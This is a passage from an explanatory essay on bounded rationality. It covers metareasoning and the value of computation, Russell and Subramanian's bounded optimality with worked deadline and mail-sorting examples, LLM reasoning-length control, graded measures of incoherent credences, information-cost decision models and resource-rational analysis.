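- Metalevel rationality: for each decision, the agent finds the best combination of computation and action, taking into account the cost of the computation.
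- Bounded optimality: the agent's program does at least as well as any other program its machine can run.

Computation takes time, so no real agent is perfectly rational except in trivial environments. Calculative rationality is achievable, but a chess program that has it may take 10^50 times too long to find the right move. Early AI researchers such as John McCarthy accepted such delays at first because they wanted to establish what a program could do in principle and make it faster later. Russell and Subramanian suspected, though they couldn't prove it, that programs designed this way are poor starting points for practical ones. AIXItl seems to support their suspicion, since nothing in its design suggests how to make it fast.

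### Reasoning about how long to reason

Metalevel rationality is an obvious response to the problem of delay. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished ordinary "type I" rationality from "type II" rationality, which maximises expected utility after taking into account the time and other resources that deliberation uses. An agent that tries to do this must reason about its own reasoning, a process called metareasoning.

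Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a way to do this around 1990. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) explains their central quantity, the value of computation. For a computation c, it is

VOC(c) = (expected utility of the best-looking action after c) − (expected utility of the best-looking action now) − (cost of c).

The agent performs whichever computation has the highest value, and stops thinking and acts when no computation has a positive value.

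Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed reward of 6 or a gamble that is equally likely to yield 10 or nothing. Without further thought, it should take the 6. If it first did a calculation that revealed the gamble's outcome, it would choose the gamble and get 10 half the time and take the 6 the other half, for an average of 8. If doing the calculation reduces the reward by 1, the calculation's value is 8 − 6 − 1 = 1, so the agent should do it. If it reduces the reward by 3, its value is −1, so the agent should take the 6 without calculating.

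This rule can stop an agent too early. Suppose the calculation has two steps, each of which lowers the net value by 0.5, and the first step reveals nothing by itself. The first step has a value of −0.5, so an agent that considers one step at a time will never start, even though both steps together are worth doing. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes a more complete approach, in which the agent plans a series of computations as it would plan a series of actions. The value of each computation then includes the value of the later ones it makes possible.

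In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) recalls using metareasoning to control a program's search through possible moves in a game. Human chess players examine at most a few dozen of the billions of possible lines. They don't spend time working out how to win after an unlikely, stupid reply from their opponent. Russell got very good results from a program that estimated which lines were worth examining.

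But estimating the value of a computation is also a computation. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) illustrates the problem with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. They could choose an amount immediately, or first choose a method for choosing it. They could also think about how to choose the method, and then about how to do that thinking. Each addition makes the description of the decision more complete in the same way as the last, so there seems to be no natural place to stop.

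Some economists have tried to show that the series leads to a definite choice. In one approach, the decision problems converge to a limit that includes every level of deliberation, and the agent should choose the best option in that limit. In another, the theorist proves that all levels beyond a certain point lead to the same action. Thorstad objects that these problems have little to do with the ones that limited agents face. Someone choosing a pension contribution, for example, does not have time to solve an infinite series of problems. Each extra level also takes much more thought than the last and soon brings hardly any benefit.

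In practice, designers stop the regress with a simple rule, such as a limit on how far ahead a chess program looks. Russell and Subramanian accept that such rules work but see no reason to think they are the best available. The rules are also hard to justify as optimal for a single decision, because some other computation might have led to a better move.

Bounded optimality justifies a simple rule by how well it works over many decisions. A program that always thinks for ten seconds may be better than one that spends half its time deciding how long to think. The designer scores each program by its results, which already reflect any time spent on such metareasoning, so the agent doesn't have to justify its own rule for when to stop thinking.

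### From the best action to the best program

To define bounded optimality precisely, Russell and Subramanian distinguish an agent's behaviour from the program that produces it. An agent function gives the agent's action at each moment for every possible history of percepts up to then. The action may be to do nothing, as it often is while the agent is still thinking. An agent program runs on a particular machine M and produces this behaviour. Its latest action may be a response to something it observed much earlier.

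Feasible(M) is the set of agent functions that some program can produce on machine M. This set is much smaller than the set of computable functions, because a feasible function must give each action at the right time.

The designer also supplies a utility function U over histories of the world and a probability p(E) for each environment E that the agent might face. The value of an agent function f is its average utility across these environments:

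V(f) = Σ p(E) × U(the history that f produces in E).

The value V(l, M) of a program l on machine M is the value of the agent function that it produces there. Perfect rationality and bounded optimality are then

f_opt = argmax V(f), over all agent functions f,

l_opt = argmax V(l, M), over all programs l that M can run,

where "argmax" means the choice that gives the highest value. The program does not need to contain or calculate U, which only expresses what the designer wants.

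Chess under tournament rules shows the difference between the two definitions. A program could in principle find the best move against perfect play by searching every line to the end of the game. But a player who runs out of time loses, and this program would run out of time before finishing its search. It would therefore lose to almost any program that plays legal moves quickly.

Suppose the computer has 8 megabytes of memory, or 2^26 bits. It can then hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of them don't play legal chess, but because their number is finite, at least one must have the best expected score under tournament conditions. This guarantee is the definition's main attraction. Russell says he wanted a definition of intelligence that would "necessarily have a solution", unlike perfect rationality.

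Computational limits can change which behaviour is best as well as how well an agent performs. If two players with unlimited computing power play the prisoner's dilemma for a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for both to defect throughout. Russell and Subramanian mention a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players that are simple machines with a limited number of internal states. If that number grows less than exponentially with the number of rounds, there is also an equilibrium in which the players mostly cooperate. Someone who treated such players as almost ideal could therefore wrongly predict that they would always defect.

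### Good programs and bad actions

The best program for a machine may take actions that look irrational. Thorstad describes someone who decides to book the first hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. This rule saves time, but the person may pass up an excellent $100 room six miles away and end up with a barely adequate one for nearly $150.

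Russell concludes that the idea of a rational action makes no sense for a bounded system. We can only ask which configuration would do best on average across the decisions the system will face. Some psychological research is based on the same view. For example, *Computational Rationality* (Lewis, Howes and Singh, 2014) applies bounded optimality to human thought.

Thorstad thinks that if we judge actions only by the procedures behind them, we can't criticize some irrational answers and reasoning. He uses a familiar puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, though it costs 5. Trusting quick answers may be sensible in general, because checking every one would take too much effort. Thorstad thinks that this answer and the reasoning that led to it were still irrational, and that a theory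 should let us say so.

This disagreement makes little difference to a designer, because both sides can agree about which program to install. It matters more to an evaluator. A list of a system's bad choices doesn't show that its designers could have done better on the same machine. For instance, the best program for a small computer might occasionally waste a cent on a switch like Yudkowsky's if the computation needed to notice the mistake in time would cost more than a cent.

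### Three procedures and an unknown deadline

Russell and Subramanian wanted to show that someone could actually construct a bounded-optimal agent, so they began with a very simple kind. It has several decision procedures that it can run one after another. Each has a known runtime and a quality, which is the expected reward from following its recommendation. Their example uses three:

| Procedure | Quality | Runtime |
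|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 2 seconds |
| Second | 0.5 | 5 seconds |
| Third | 0.7 | 7 seconds |

When the deadline arrives, the agent follows the best recommendation it has so far. If it has none, it earns nothing.

The problem is easy if the designer knows the deadline. The agent should run the single best procedure that will finish in time, so with 6 seconds it should run the second and earn 0.5. The problem is also easy if there is no deadline but each second reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.05, the third procedure is worth 0.7 − 7 × 0.05 = 0.35, compared with 0.25 for the second and 0.1 for the first.

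Now suppose the deadline is equally likely to come at any time between 0 and 10 seconds. If the agent runs the procedures in order, the first finishes after 2 seconds and the second after 7. The third would finish after 14 seconds, which is always too late. There is a probability of 0.5 that the deadline comes while the agent has only the first recommendation, and 0.3 that it comes after the second is ready. The program's value is therefore

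0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Running only the second procedure also gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running only the third gives 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and no other order gives more than 0.25.

The tie comes from two opposing effects that happen to be equal. Running the first procedure before the second gives the agent something to act on during the second's 5 seconds, which adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. But it also delays the second procedure by 2 seconds, which subtracts 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the first procedure took only 1 second, the delay would subtract 0.05 and running both would be worth 0.30.

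This example also shows why the standard of comparison matters. A score of 0.25 looks poor next to the 0.7 that an agent would earn if it could run the third procedure instantly. But even an agent that knew each deadline in advance and always chose the best procedure for it would average only 0.37 on the same machine. Most of the shortfall from 0.7 is therefore due to the machine's speed, and the rest to not knowing the deadline. No other arrangement of the three procedures would reduce it.

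With more procedures, checking every arrangement soon becomes impractical. Russell and Subramanian prove that the agent never needs to run a better procedure before a worse one, but 40 procedures still leave 2^40 sequences, or about a trillion. Their method builds up the best sequence by recording the best way to finish each procedure at each possible time. If the 40 procedures take 1, 2, 3, ..., 40 seconds, this requires roughly 1.3 million steps.

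### Sorting mail

Russell and Subramanian applied this method to a simulated machine that scans the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The machine must finish each letter before the next one arrives, so the deadline varies. A correctly sorted letter scores 1 and a letter in the wrong bin scores 0. The machine can also reject a letter if it has no sufficiently reliable answer.

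The real system that inspired the example used a single neural network to read the postcodes. In the simulation, the designer could choose from 40 networks with different runtimes. Russell and Subramanian assumed that a network that runs for time t reads a proportion 1 − e^(−0.9t) of postcodes correctly. The fastest network would therefore read 59% correctly, and one that takes five times as long would read 99%.

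Of the arrival rates tested, the best sequence of networks and the best single network both performed best at about six letters per minute, where the sequence did about 7% better without any extra computing power. At slower rates, the sequence's advantage came from rejecting fewer letters, because a fast network had already produced an answer if the next letter came early. The advantage grew as arrival times became more variable.

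Russell and Subramanian draw the general lesson that an agent in an unpredictable environment should have several default behaviours, ranging from quick and crude to slow and careful. This design principle follows from an analysis of limited agents, and designers could apply it well beyond mail. The 7% figure is less general because it depends on the assumed accuracy of the networks. The simulation also left out the fact that some handwriting is harder to read.

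Designers rarely know the exact quality of each procedure in advance, so Russell and Subramanian also considered agents that use learned procedures. If each learned procedure is within 0.01 of the best one with the same runtime, and the designer's estimate of its quality is also within 0.01, the resulting agent falls short of the best possible agent of this kind by at most 0.01 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.03. Their theorem gives the probability that this guarantee holds, based on the reliability of the learning method.

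### Ignoring constant factors

Exact bounded optimality is so strict that a program can fail to meet it because one instruction takes slightly too long. Computer scientists avoid a similar problem by comparing algorithms by how quickly their runtime grows with input size and ignoring constant factors.

Russell and Subramanian propose a relaxed standard of the same kind, which they call asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l meets it if, for some fixed numbers k and n₀,

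V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every program l′ and every n > n₀.

V* is a program's worst score among environments of complexity n, and kM is a version of machine M that runs k times as fast. If k is 3, for example, tripling the machine's speed would make up for all the program's faults in sufficiently complex environments.

The standard means little if k is enormous, as it would be for AIXItl, which needs vastly more computing time than the programs it matches.

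For the simple agents with decision procedures, k can be as low as 4, even if the designer doesn't know when the deadline will come. Russell and Subramanian construct a universal program that runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. Of the three procedures in the earlier example, none can finish within 1 second, the first is best for 2 and 4 seconds, and the third is best for 8. The universal program therefore runs the first procedure twice and then the third.

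On a machine four times as fast, it finishes these after 0.5, 1 and 2.75 seconds. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any time up to 10 seconds, its value is

0.225 × 0.2 + 0.725 × 0.7 = 0.5525.

This is more than twice the 0.25 that the best program achieves on the original machine, but much of the improvement comes from the faster machine. On the original machine, the universal program would achieve only 0.16. A program designed for this range of deadlines could achieve 0.5775 on the faster machine, so the universal program loses about 4% because it was not designed for those deadlines.

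A factor of four is enough because the deadlines double. Suppose a rival program acts after t seconds. The first deadline of at least t seconds is less than 2t. The deadlines up to and including that one add up to less than twice its length, so the universal program needs less than 4t seconds to work through them. On the faster machine, it will finish within t seconds.

If there is no deadline but a recommendation loses value the longer it takes, the universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. Russell and Subramanian give it a target quality and let it act as soon as it has a recommendation that meets the target. They call this target an "aspiration level", a term from Simon's work on satisficing, though here it helps to make a program nearly optimal.

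### What the definition leaves to the designer

Bounded optimality guarantees that a best program exists for a given machine but doesn't show how to find it. Russell and Subramanian say they have not identified the best chess program for a computer with 8 megabytes of memory. There are 2^(2^26) possible programs, far too many to try.

Even with unlimited time, no general method could always find the best program. Suppose a machine can hold only two programs, one that always chooses YES and one that always chooses NO, and is given the earlier $10 offer about whether some other program halts. One of the two is bounded-optimal for this offer, but a method that identified it for every such offer would solve the halting problem. Under bounded optimality, the designer therefore faces the uncomputable task instead of the agent.

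A defender can reply that designers don't need a method that works in every case. Russell and Subramanian solve the problem completely for one simple kind of agent, and expect learning to play a large part in finding good designs for more complex ones. From the definition, designers also know to measure the performance of the whole program on its machine, including any time it wastes. A designer who improved only a chess program's moves might produce one that always loses on time.

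Someone who found the best program might also be unable to prove that it was the best. This would require showing that no other program does better, and mathematicians have made little progress on questions of this kind. For example, nobody has proved that checking beliefs for consistency must sometimes be slow. This is a version of the P versus NP problem, the best-known open question in the theory of computation.

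Russell and Subramanian avoid the issue in their proofs by taking the runtime and quality of each procedure as given. They show that a sequence is the best arrangement of the available networks, but not that nobody could build a better network. Relaxing the standard to asymptotic bounded optimality doesn't remove the difficulty either. For ordinary computational problems with a right answer, a program meets this standard if and only if no algorithm is faster by more than a constant factor. Proving that a program meets it with a modest factor still requires ruling out every algorithm that is faster by more than that factor.

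A program can be excellent even if nobody can prove it is the best, and designers can compare two programs by testing them. But without a proof, they can't rule out that a much better program exists.

### Which machine, and which world?

The best program also depends on the machine. Under Turing's definition of computability, the same functions are computable on any reasonable design of computer, which is one reason the definition has been so useful. But the best program for one computer may not even run on another, so a theory of bounded optimality is less likely to yield principles that apply to all agents.

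Russell and Subramanian speculate that good designs will often remain good when the speed or size of the machine changes. They except very small machines, where a slight change in memory may require a completely different program, and machines powerful enough to compute perfect choices, where no compromise is necessary. Their speculation is plausible for the mail sorter, since a mixture of fast and slow networks would be useful on many machines, but they offer no proof that it holds for more complicated agents.

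The choice of environments may be a bigger problem for a general agent. In the example with three procedures, if deadlines are spread evenly from 0 to 10 seconds, running only the second procedure is worth the same as running the first and then the second. If every deadline came at 4 seconds, running only the second would earn nothing, while running both would earn 0.2. If every deadline came at 6 seconds, running only the second would earn 0.5, and running both would still earn 0.2. A designer who relied on the wrong probabilities could easily install the wrong program.

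The designers of a mail sorter can measure how often letters arrive, but nobody can list the situations a general agent will meet, let alone assign a probability to each. One could include every computable environment and give more weight to the simpler ones, as AIXI does, but which program is best would then depend on the universal machine used to measure simplicity. With the universal program, the designer doesn't need to know the deadline but still has to know the quality of each procedure.

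Learning also complicates the choice of program, because an agent's actions may affect the situations it meets later. If the agent's program is too small to hold everything it might need, there may be no single configuration that stays optimal. Russell and Subramanian suggest that such an agent would have to plan for a shorter period and rewrite itself as its program became obsolete.

Russell still defended the approach in 2017. He called perfect rationality "a nonstarter" as an objective for AI, because programs can't maximise utility even on a chessboard, and the real world is far bigger. He thought researchers could make progress on bounded optimality by starting with very restricted machines and environments. For more general agents, he put his hopes in metareasoning. People can learn both chess and backgammon without an engineer designing a new algorithm for each, so he thought both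 abilities must come from a general process for deciding what is worth thinking about.

### How long language models should think

Metareasoning has recently become a practical concern for developers of large language models. Many of these models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Longer reasoning often improves answers to hard questions, but it takes more computation and may not improve answers to easy ones.

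*MetaCtrl* (2026) describes overthinking in these models as a failure of metareasoning. On this account, a model should continue only as long as the expected benefit of more reasoning outweighs the resources it uses, the same rule by which an agent decides when to stop calculating and take the 6. But the benefit changes as the reasoning proceeds. A model may have good reason to continue once it has found a promising approach, but may do better to stop or try something else if it keeps repeating itself. *MetaCtrl* therefore uses a separate controller to decide this as the model works, instead of setting a limit in advance or training the model to write less.

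An agent can also think too little, or about the wrong things. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes an agent with an explicit step for deciding what to work on next, and compares it with agents that lack this step on four benchmarks and with three frontier models. This agent did better in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, and it often kept improving with larger budgets when the others had stopped. It produced a correct candidate answer in more runs and was better at judging its own work.

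It also used more of the computation available to it, so part of its advantage may come from computing more rather than from choosing better what to compute. These results suggest that metareasoning is useful to current systems, but they don't show that any of these agents is close to bounded-optimal. Showing that would require comparing the agent with every program that could run within the same budget, and experimenters can test only a few.

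*Thinking Before Thinking* also observes that deciding what to do becomes a substantial task as runs get longer. The regress then becomes a question of how to divide a limited amount of reasoning between choosing what to think about and working on the problem. If an agent can generate 10,000 words of reasoning and uses 3,000 to decide what to think about, only 7,000 remain for the problem. A developer can test this division by comparing it with others that have the same total, without working out the value of every possible thought.

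## Different ways of falling short of the ideal, and how to measure them

Bounded agents fall short of the ideal in different ways, and fixing one fault may not fix another. A forecaster may give rain and no rain probabilities that add up to 1.2. A driver who knows which road is quicker may still take the usual one out of habit. A chess player may sensibly judge each position they consider but lose because they considered too few. An agent with gaps in its preferences, like the one choosing between the egg and the album, need not have any of these faults. Theorists have developed separate tools for incoherent beliefs, unreliable choices and limited thought.

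### Measuring incoherence by sure losses

The probability axioms sort beliefs only into coherent and incoherent. By that standard, someone whose credences in A and not-A add up to 1.01 is no better than someone whose credences add up to 2. *Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) proposed grading incoherent beliefs by how much a gambler could be certain to win from someone who holds them.

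Suppose a bookmaker has a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A. A gambler can make a Dutch book by selling the bookmaker two tickets at 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if A is true and one that pays $1 if A is false. The gambler is certain to make 20 cents.

The gambler could make $20 by selling a hundred of each ticket, so the loss has to be divided by the size of the bets. The degree of incoherence is 0.2 if size means the largest single stake, and 0.1 if it means the total of the stakes. Schervish and colleagues also consider measuring a bet by the most that one side could lose on it, which is the deposit that side would have to put down. Oddly, the ratio is then 1 whether a bookmaker pays $1.10 or $5 for a note worth exactly $1, because its certain loss (10 cents or $4) is also the most it can lose.

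When agents have many beliefs, measuring their losses against the largest stake can rank them differently from measuring against the total. For example, one agent might give 0.65 to both heads and tails on the first of four coins and be coherent about the rest, while another gives 0.55 to both heads and tails on all four. If no ticket pays more than $1, the first agent can be made to lose 30 cents and the second 40 cents, so the second seems more incoherent. But as a share of the total stakes, the first loses 15% and the second 5%. The largest stake is more useful for judging how much is wrong overall, and the total for finding the worst single fault.

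Another approach is to measure how far an agent's credences are from the nearest coherent ones. Staffel (2019), in *Unsettled Thoughts*, compares several such distances and finds that they can rank the same agents differently. One of them is the smallest total change that would make the credences coherent, which equals the greatest sure loss if no ticket pays more than $1. For example, credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation must come down by 0.2 in total, and the greatest sure loss is $0.20. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, use this connection with betting to judge how agents with incoherent credences should learn.

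An evaluator can sometimes apply these measures without asking an agent for its credences. Schervish and colleagues describe a statistician who must decide whether a quantity is 0 or 1, where both mistakes are equally bad. Whatever her instrument's precision, she rejects 0 only if a reading that high would occur at most 5% of the time when the quantity is 0. She decides as if she had started with a credence of 0.76 that the quantity is 0 if the instrument's typical error is 1, and 0.67 if it is 2. But the instrument's precision is not evidence about the quantity, so a gambler can exploit the discrepancy. When bets are measured by the most the statistician could lose, her degree of incoherence reaches about 0.08.

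### Equal losses and unequal errors

Two agents can be equally incoherent even though one is much closer to the truth. A common measure of inaccuracy is squared error, the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one).

| Credences in A and not-A | Greatest sure loss | Squared error if A is true | Squared error if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
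| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 | 1.28 |

An agent with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A can suffer the same guaranteed loss as one with credences of 0.9 and 0.3. The second agent is far more accurate if A is true and far less accurate if A is false. Moving to the nearest coherent credences would reduce each agent's squared error by 0.02, whether or not A is true. This guaranteed gain is small compared with what either agent would gain from good evidence about A.

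Staffel shows that an incoherent agent can always move towards coherence in a way that reduces its sure losses and makes it more accurate in every possible case, if distance from coherence is measured suitably. This answers the objection that agents shouldn't be measured against an unattainable ideal because getting closer to it might not benefit them until they reach it.

But not every step towards coherence is on such a path. If the agent with 0.6 and 0.6 moved to 0.9 and 0.2, its greatest sure loss would fall from 0.2 to 0.1, but its squared error would rise from 0.52 to 1.45 if A were false. In *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, De Bona and Staffel (2017) therefore describe becoming less incoherent and becoming more accurate as compatible but not equivalent aims.

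### When a partial repair makes matters worse

A repair can increase incoherence if it corrects one belief and ignores others that depend on it. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in each of four statements about a coin toss: "it landed heads", "it did not land tails", "the tails side is face down" and "it landed tails". The first three are equivalent, so the only conflict is with the fourth, and the greatest sure loss is 0.2. The agent notices that its credences in heads and tails add up to 1.2, so it lowers its credence in "it landed heads" to 0.4. Those two credences now add up to 1, but the first no longer matches the agent's credences in the two equivalent statements, and the greatest sure loss doubles to 0.4. Lowering the credence in "it landed tails" to 0.4 instead would have made the agent coherent.

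A repair that reduces incoherence may still lead to worse decisions. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* discusses Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads but has a credence of 0.2 in both heads and tails. The nearest coherent credences by squared distance are 0.5 and 0.5. Adopting these would remove his exposure to a sure loss and cut his squared error from 0.68 to 0.50 however the coin lands.

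Now suppose he has to choose between two options:

| | Heads | Tails | Expected value, given the true chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Option G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

If Joshua works from his credence in heads, he will choose G, the better option, as long as that credence is below 1/3. If he works from his credence in tails, he will choose G only when that credence is above 2/3. At the start, only his credence in heads leads him to the right choice. If both credences are 0.5, neither does. If he instead keeps his original credence in heads and raises his credence in tails to 0.8, both do, and his expected squared error falls further, to 0.32.

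Konek concludes that sure loss is a poor measure of how well beliefs guide action, since a conspiracy theorist and an excellent forecaster may both be immune to it. He proposes measuring the value of the choices that the beliefs lead to instead. He argues that if this measure and the measure of accuracy are similar enough, some way of approaching coherence is guaranteed to improve both.

Staffel's theory can partly handle Joshua's case. Jackson explains in *Settling the Unsettled* that Staffel favours combining all the requirements of rationality and measuring the distance to the nearest credences that satisfy them together. If one requirement is to match known chances, the only acceptable credences for Joshua are 0.2 and 0.8. De Bona and Staffel likewise recommend small adjustments only to agents who don't know where their incoherence comes from. They hold that an agent that finds the mistake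 should correct it, even if that requires a larger change. Jackson regrets that Staffel offers her theory as a way to evaluate thinkers but not as advice on how to change their minds. The theory is similarly more useful to an AI designer for measuring how far an agent falls short of the ideal than for deciding how to correct it.

### Learning with incoherent beliefs

An agent that can't remove all its incoherence still has to learn. Conditionalization isn't defined for incoherent credences, so De Bona and Staffel propose that such an agent should at least avoid learning plans that add to its sure losses.

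In one of their examples, restated here in terms of weather, Jane and Clara both have a credence of 0.4 that tomorrow will be windy and wet, 0.4 that it will be windy and dry, 0.9 that it will be windy, and 0.1 that it will be calm. The first two should add up to the third but total only 0.8, so both women face a sure loss of 0.1. If they learn that it is windy, Jane plans to have a credence of 0.5 that it is wet, and Clara plans to have a credence of 0.3.

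Both will then be coherent if each also adjusts her credence in dry weather. But a gambler who knows their plans can include bets that take effect only if it is windy. With these bets, Jane's greatest sure loss stays at 0.1, while Clara's rises to 0.23. Any planned credence between 4/9 and 5/9 would not increase the loss. An evaluator can therefore distinguish faults in an agent's existing beliefs from faults in how it plans to learn.

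Babic, in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, doubts that degrees of incoherence are a fair measure of which of two agents is more rational. In his example, two incoherent agents toss a coin to learn about its bias. Both update by multiplying their old credences by the probability of the result, and neither rescales the new credences to make them coherent. The agent that was more coherent remains so if the coin lands heads, but becomes the less coherent one if it lands tails, although neither has made a new mistake. The example depends on carrying the old incoherence through the update, whereas De Bona and Staffel's rule gives the agents coherent credences afterwards. Still, the example is a reason not to judge a system from a single measurement, because its score may depend on the evidence it happened to see.

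### Buying coherence at the price of quality

Coherence can also be expensive. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* argues that bounded agents must often choose between methods that make their judgements more coherent and methods that make them more accurate. One of its examples is a buyer choosing between three cars:

| | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| Car A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
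| Car B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| Car C | $17,800 | 1 star |

A buyer who always takes the cheapest car, and looks at safety only to break ties, is coherent but will accept a dangerous car to save a few dollars. A more sensible buyer chooses the safer car when prices differ by less than $1,000, and the cheaper car otherwise. Suppose car A is safer than B and B is safer than C, with less than $1,000 between A and B and between B and C. This buyer prefers A to B and B to C. But if C is $1,200 cheaper than A, the buyer also prefers C to A, so the preferences form a cycle.

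Other rules would avoid the circle. A buyer who treated each star as worth $500 would rank A first, then C, then B, and would still take safety into account. But this buyer must choose an exchange rate and apply it to every car. When there are more features to compare, a bounded agent may reasonably prefer the cruder rule, especially if nobody will offer it a series of trades. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* adds that an agent with many specialised methods tends to do better on varied problems but risks giving different answers to the same problem at different times.

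Incoherence over mathematics is harder to measure usefully. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, suggest using degrees of incoherence as a guide to uncertainty about logic and mathematics, so that a theory could represent learning by thinking or computing. But distance from coherence can barely separate sensible uncertainty from confident error. For example, ten statements might assign the ten possible values to a distant digit of pi. A sensible person gives each a credence of 0.1. The only coherent credences for someone who knows the rules of arithmetic are 1 for the true statement and 0 for the others, so the sensible person's total distance from coherence is 0.9 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.8, while the distance for someone who is certain of a wrong digit is only slightly larger, at 2.

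Squared error separates the two people much better, giving them scores of 0.9 and 2. But the evaluator has to know the digit to use either measure. Checking that the ten credences add up to 1 is much easier, but both people pass that test.

### Paying for information

An agent with coherent beliefs and clear preferences may still fail to choose the best option reliably. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun modelled this kind of limit in *Thermodynamics as a Theory of Decision-Making with Information-Processing Costs* (2013). Their agent starts with a probability p₀(x) of taking each option x, which might represent its habits. Deliberation changes these to new probabilities p(x), and the agent pays for the change. It chooses the new probabilities that maximise

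Σ p(x) × U(x) − (1/β) × Σ p(x) × log[p(x)/p₀(x)].

The first sum is expected utility. The second, known as relative entropy, measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and here uses natural logarithms. The resource parameter β sets the price, so a larger β makes information cheaper. The solution is

p(x) = p₀(x) × e^(βU(x)) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

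Substituting the solution back into the first formula shows why it is best. The agent's score for any probabilities p is (1/β) × log Z, minus 1/β times the relative entropy between p and the solution. Relative entropy is never negative and is zero only when the two match, so the agent scores highest when p equals the solution.

Suppose one option has a utility of 1, another has a utility of 0, and the agent starts with equal odds:

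| Resource parameter β | Probability of the better option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.95 |

In the limit where β is 0, the penalty for using information is so large that the agent keeps its starting odds. When β is 1, choosing the better option 73% of the time scores 0.62 after the information penalty. Always choosing it would score only 0.31, and keeping the starting odds would score 0.50.

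An agent needs a higher β to overcome a habit when it favours the worse option. If habit gives the better option only a 10% chance, the agent chooses it 23% of the time when β is 1 and 69% when β is 3. The formula thus describes an agent that makes mistakes, but makes fewer of them when more is at stake.

An observer can't recover both the agent's preferences and its resources from these choices. A utility gap of 1 with a β of 3 gives the same probabilities as a gap of 3 with a β of 1, so an agent that cares a little and thinks hard can look the same as one that cares a lot and thinks poorly. The probabilities also depend on how the theorist lists the options. If the worse option is a bus journey and the gap and β are both 1, listing red and blue buses separately, with equal starting odds for all three options, lowers the chance of taking the better option from 73% to 58%.

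A further limitation is that information is only one of the resources a decision can require. Suppose there are 1,000 options with equal starting odds, one worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. Taking the good option 95% of the time requires about thirteen times as much information as it would with only two options. But an agent that inspected the options one by one would need to be ready to inspect up to about 950 of them, compared with just one if there were two options. Ortega and Braun's rule is therefore better suited to an agent whose main difficulty is acting reliably on what it knows than to one whose main difficulty is searching.

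### Making the best use of limited thought

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths focus on the steps of thinking themselves. In *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020), they apply the idea behind bounded optimality to the human mind, and ask which of the algorithms available to a brain makes the best use of its limited resources. Their method has five steps:

1. Describe the problem that some mental ability solves, and the ideal solution.
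2. Propose a set of algorithms that the mind might use, with the cost of running each and the value of a more accurate answer.
3. Find the algorithm that strikes the best balance.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. Revise the assumptions and repeat.

They apply it to anchoring, for example. When people estimate an unfamiliar number, they often start from an available figure and adjust it too little. Suppose the starting figure is wrong by 16, each adjustment halves the error, and the effort of an adjustment is as bad as an error of 3. Error plus effort is then 16 with no adjustments, 8 + 3 = 11 with one, 4 + 6 = 10 with two, and 2 + 9 = 11 with three. The best policy is to stop after two adjustments and accept an error of 4, which psychologists would call a bias if they ignored the effort.

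Critics worry that a theorist can excuse any behaviour by choosing a suitable cost. In the example, stopping after two adjustments is optimal if each costs between 2 and 4, stopping after one is optimal if each costs between 4 and 8, and making none is optimal if each costs more than 8. If the theorist sets the cost after watching someone stop, the theory can't fail. Shah's construction had the same problem, because it could be used to produce a utility function that rewarded an agent for whatever it did.

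The best defence is to fix the cost and then change something else. If an adjustment costs 3 and the experimenter doubles the penalty for errors, the best policy is to make three adjustments, which leaves an error of 2. Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues ran experiments of this kind in *Empirical Evidence for Resource-Rational Anchoring and Adjustment* (2018). As the theory predicts, people adjusted further when the penalty for errors was higher and less when the penalty for taking time was higher.

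Theorists can also base the limits they assume on evidence from other tasks. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychologists once put the capacity of short-term memory at about seven items, but later work suggests it may be as low as four. An account of someone's reasoning that requires them to hold twelve unrelated items in mind would therefore be hard to defend, though one that requires five would be harder to rule out. A programmer can measure an AI system's memory and running time much more exactly, which leaves less room for convenient assumptions, but still has to decide how much a second of computation is worth.

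### Architectures for different amounts of resources

The best way to think may itself change as an agent gains resources. Omohundro took up this question in *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* (2012), which refined his earlier picture of AI systems as rational agents. He arranged agent architectures in a sequence, from those that suit the most limited agents to those that need the most computation:

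1. Stimulus and response, in which the agent reacts to each situation in a fixed way.
2. Simple learning, which adjusts those reactions according to their results.
3. Episodic memory, which stores particular past events for later use.
4. Deliberation, in which the agent compares possible actions before it acts.
5. Metareasoning, which decides what is worth deliberating about.
6. Self-improvement, in which the agent redesigns its own program.
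7. Full rationality.

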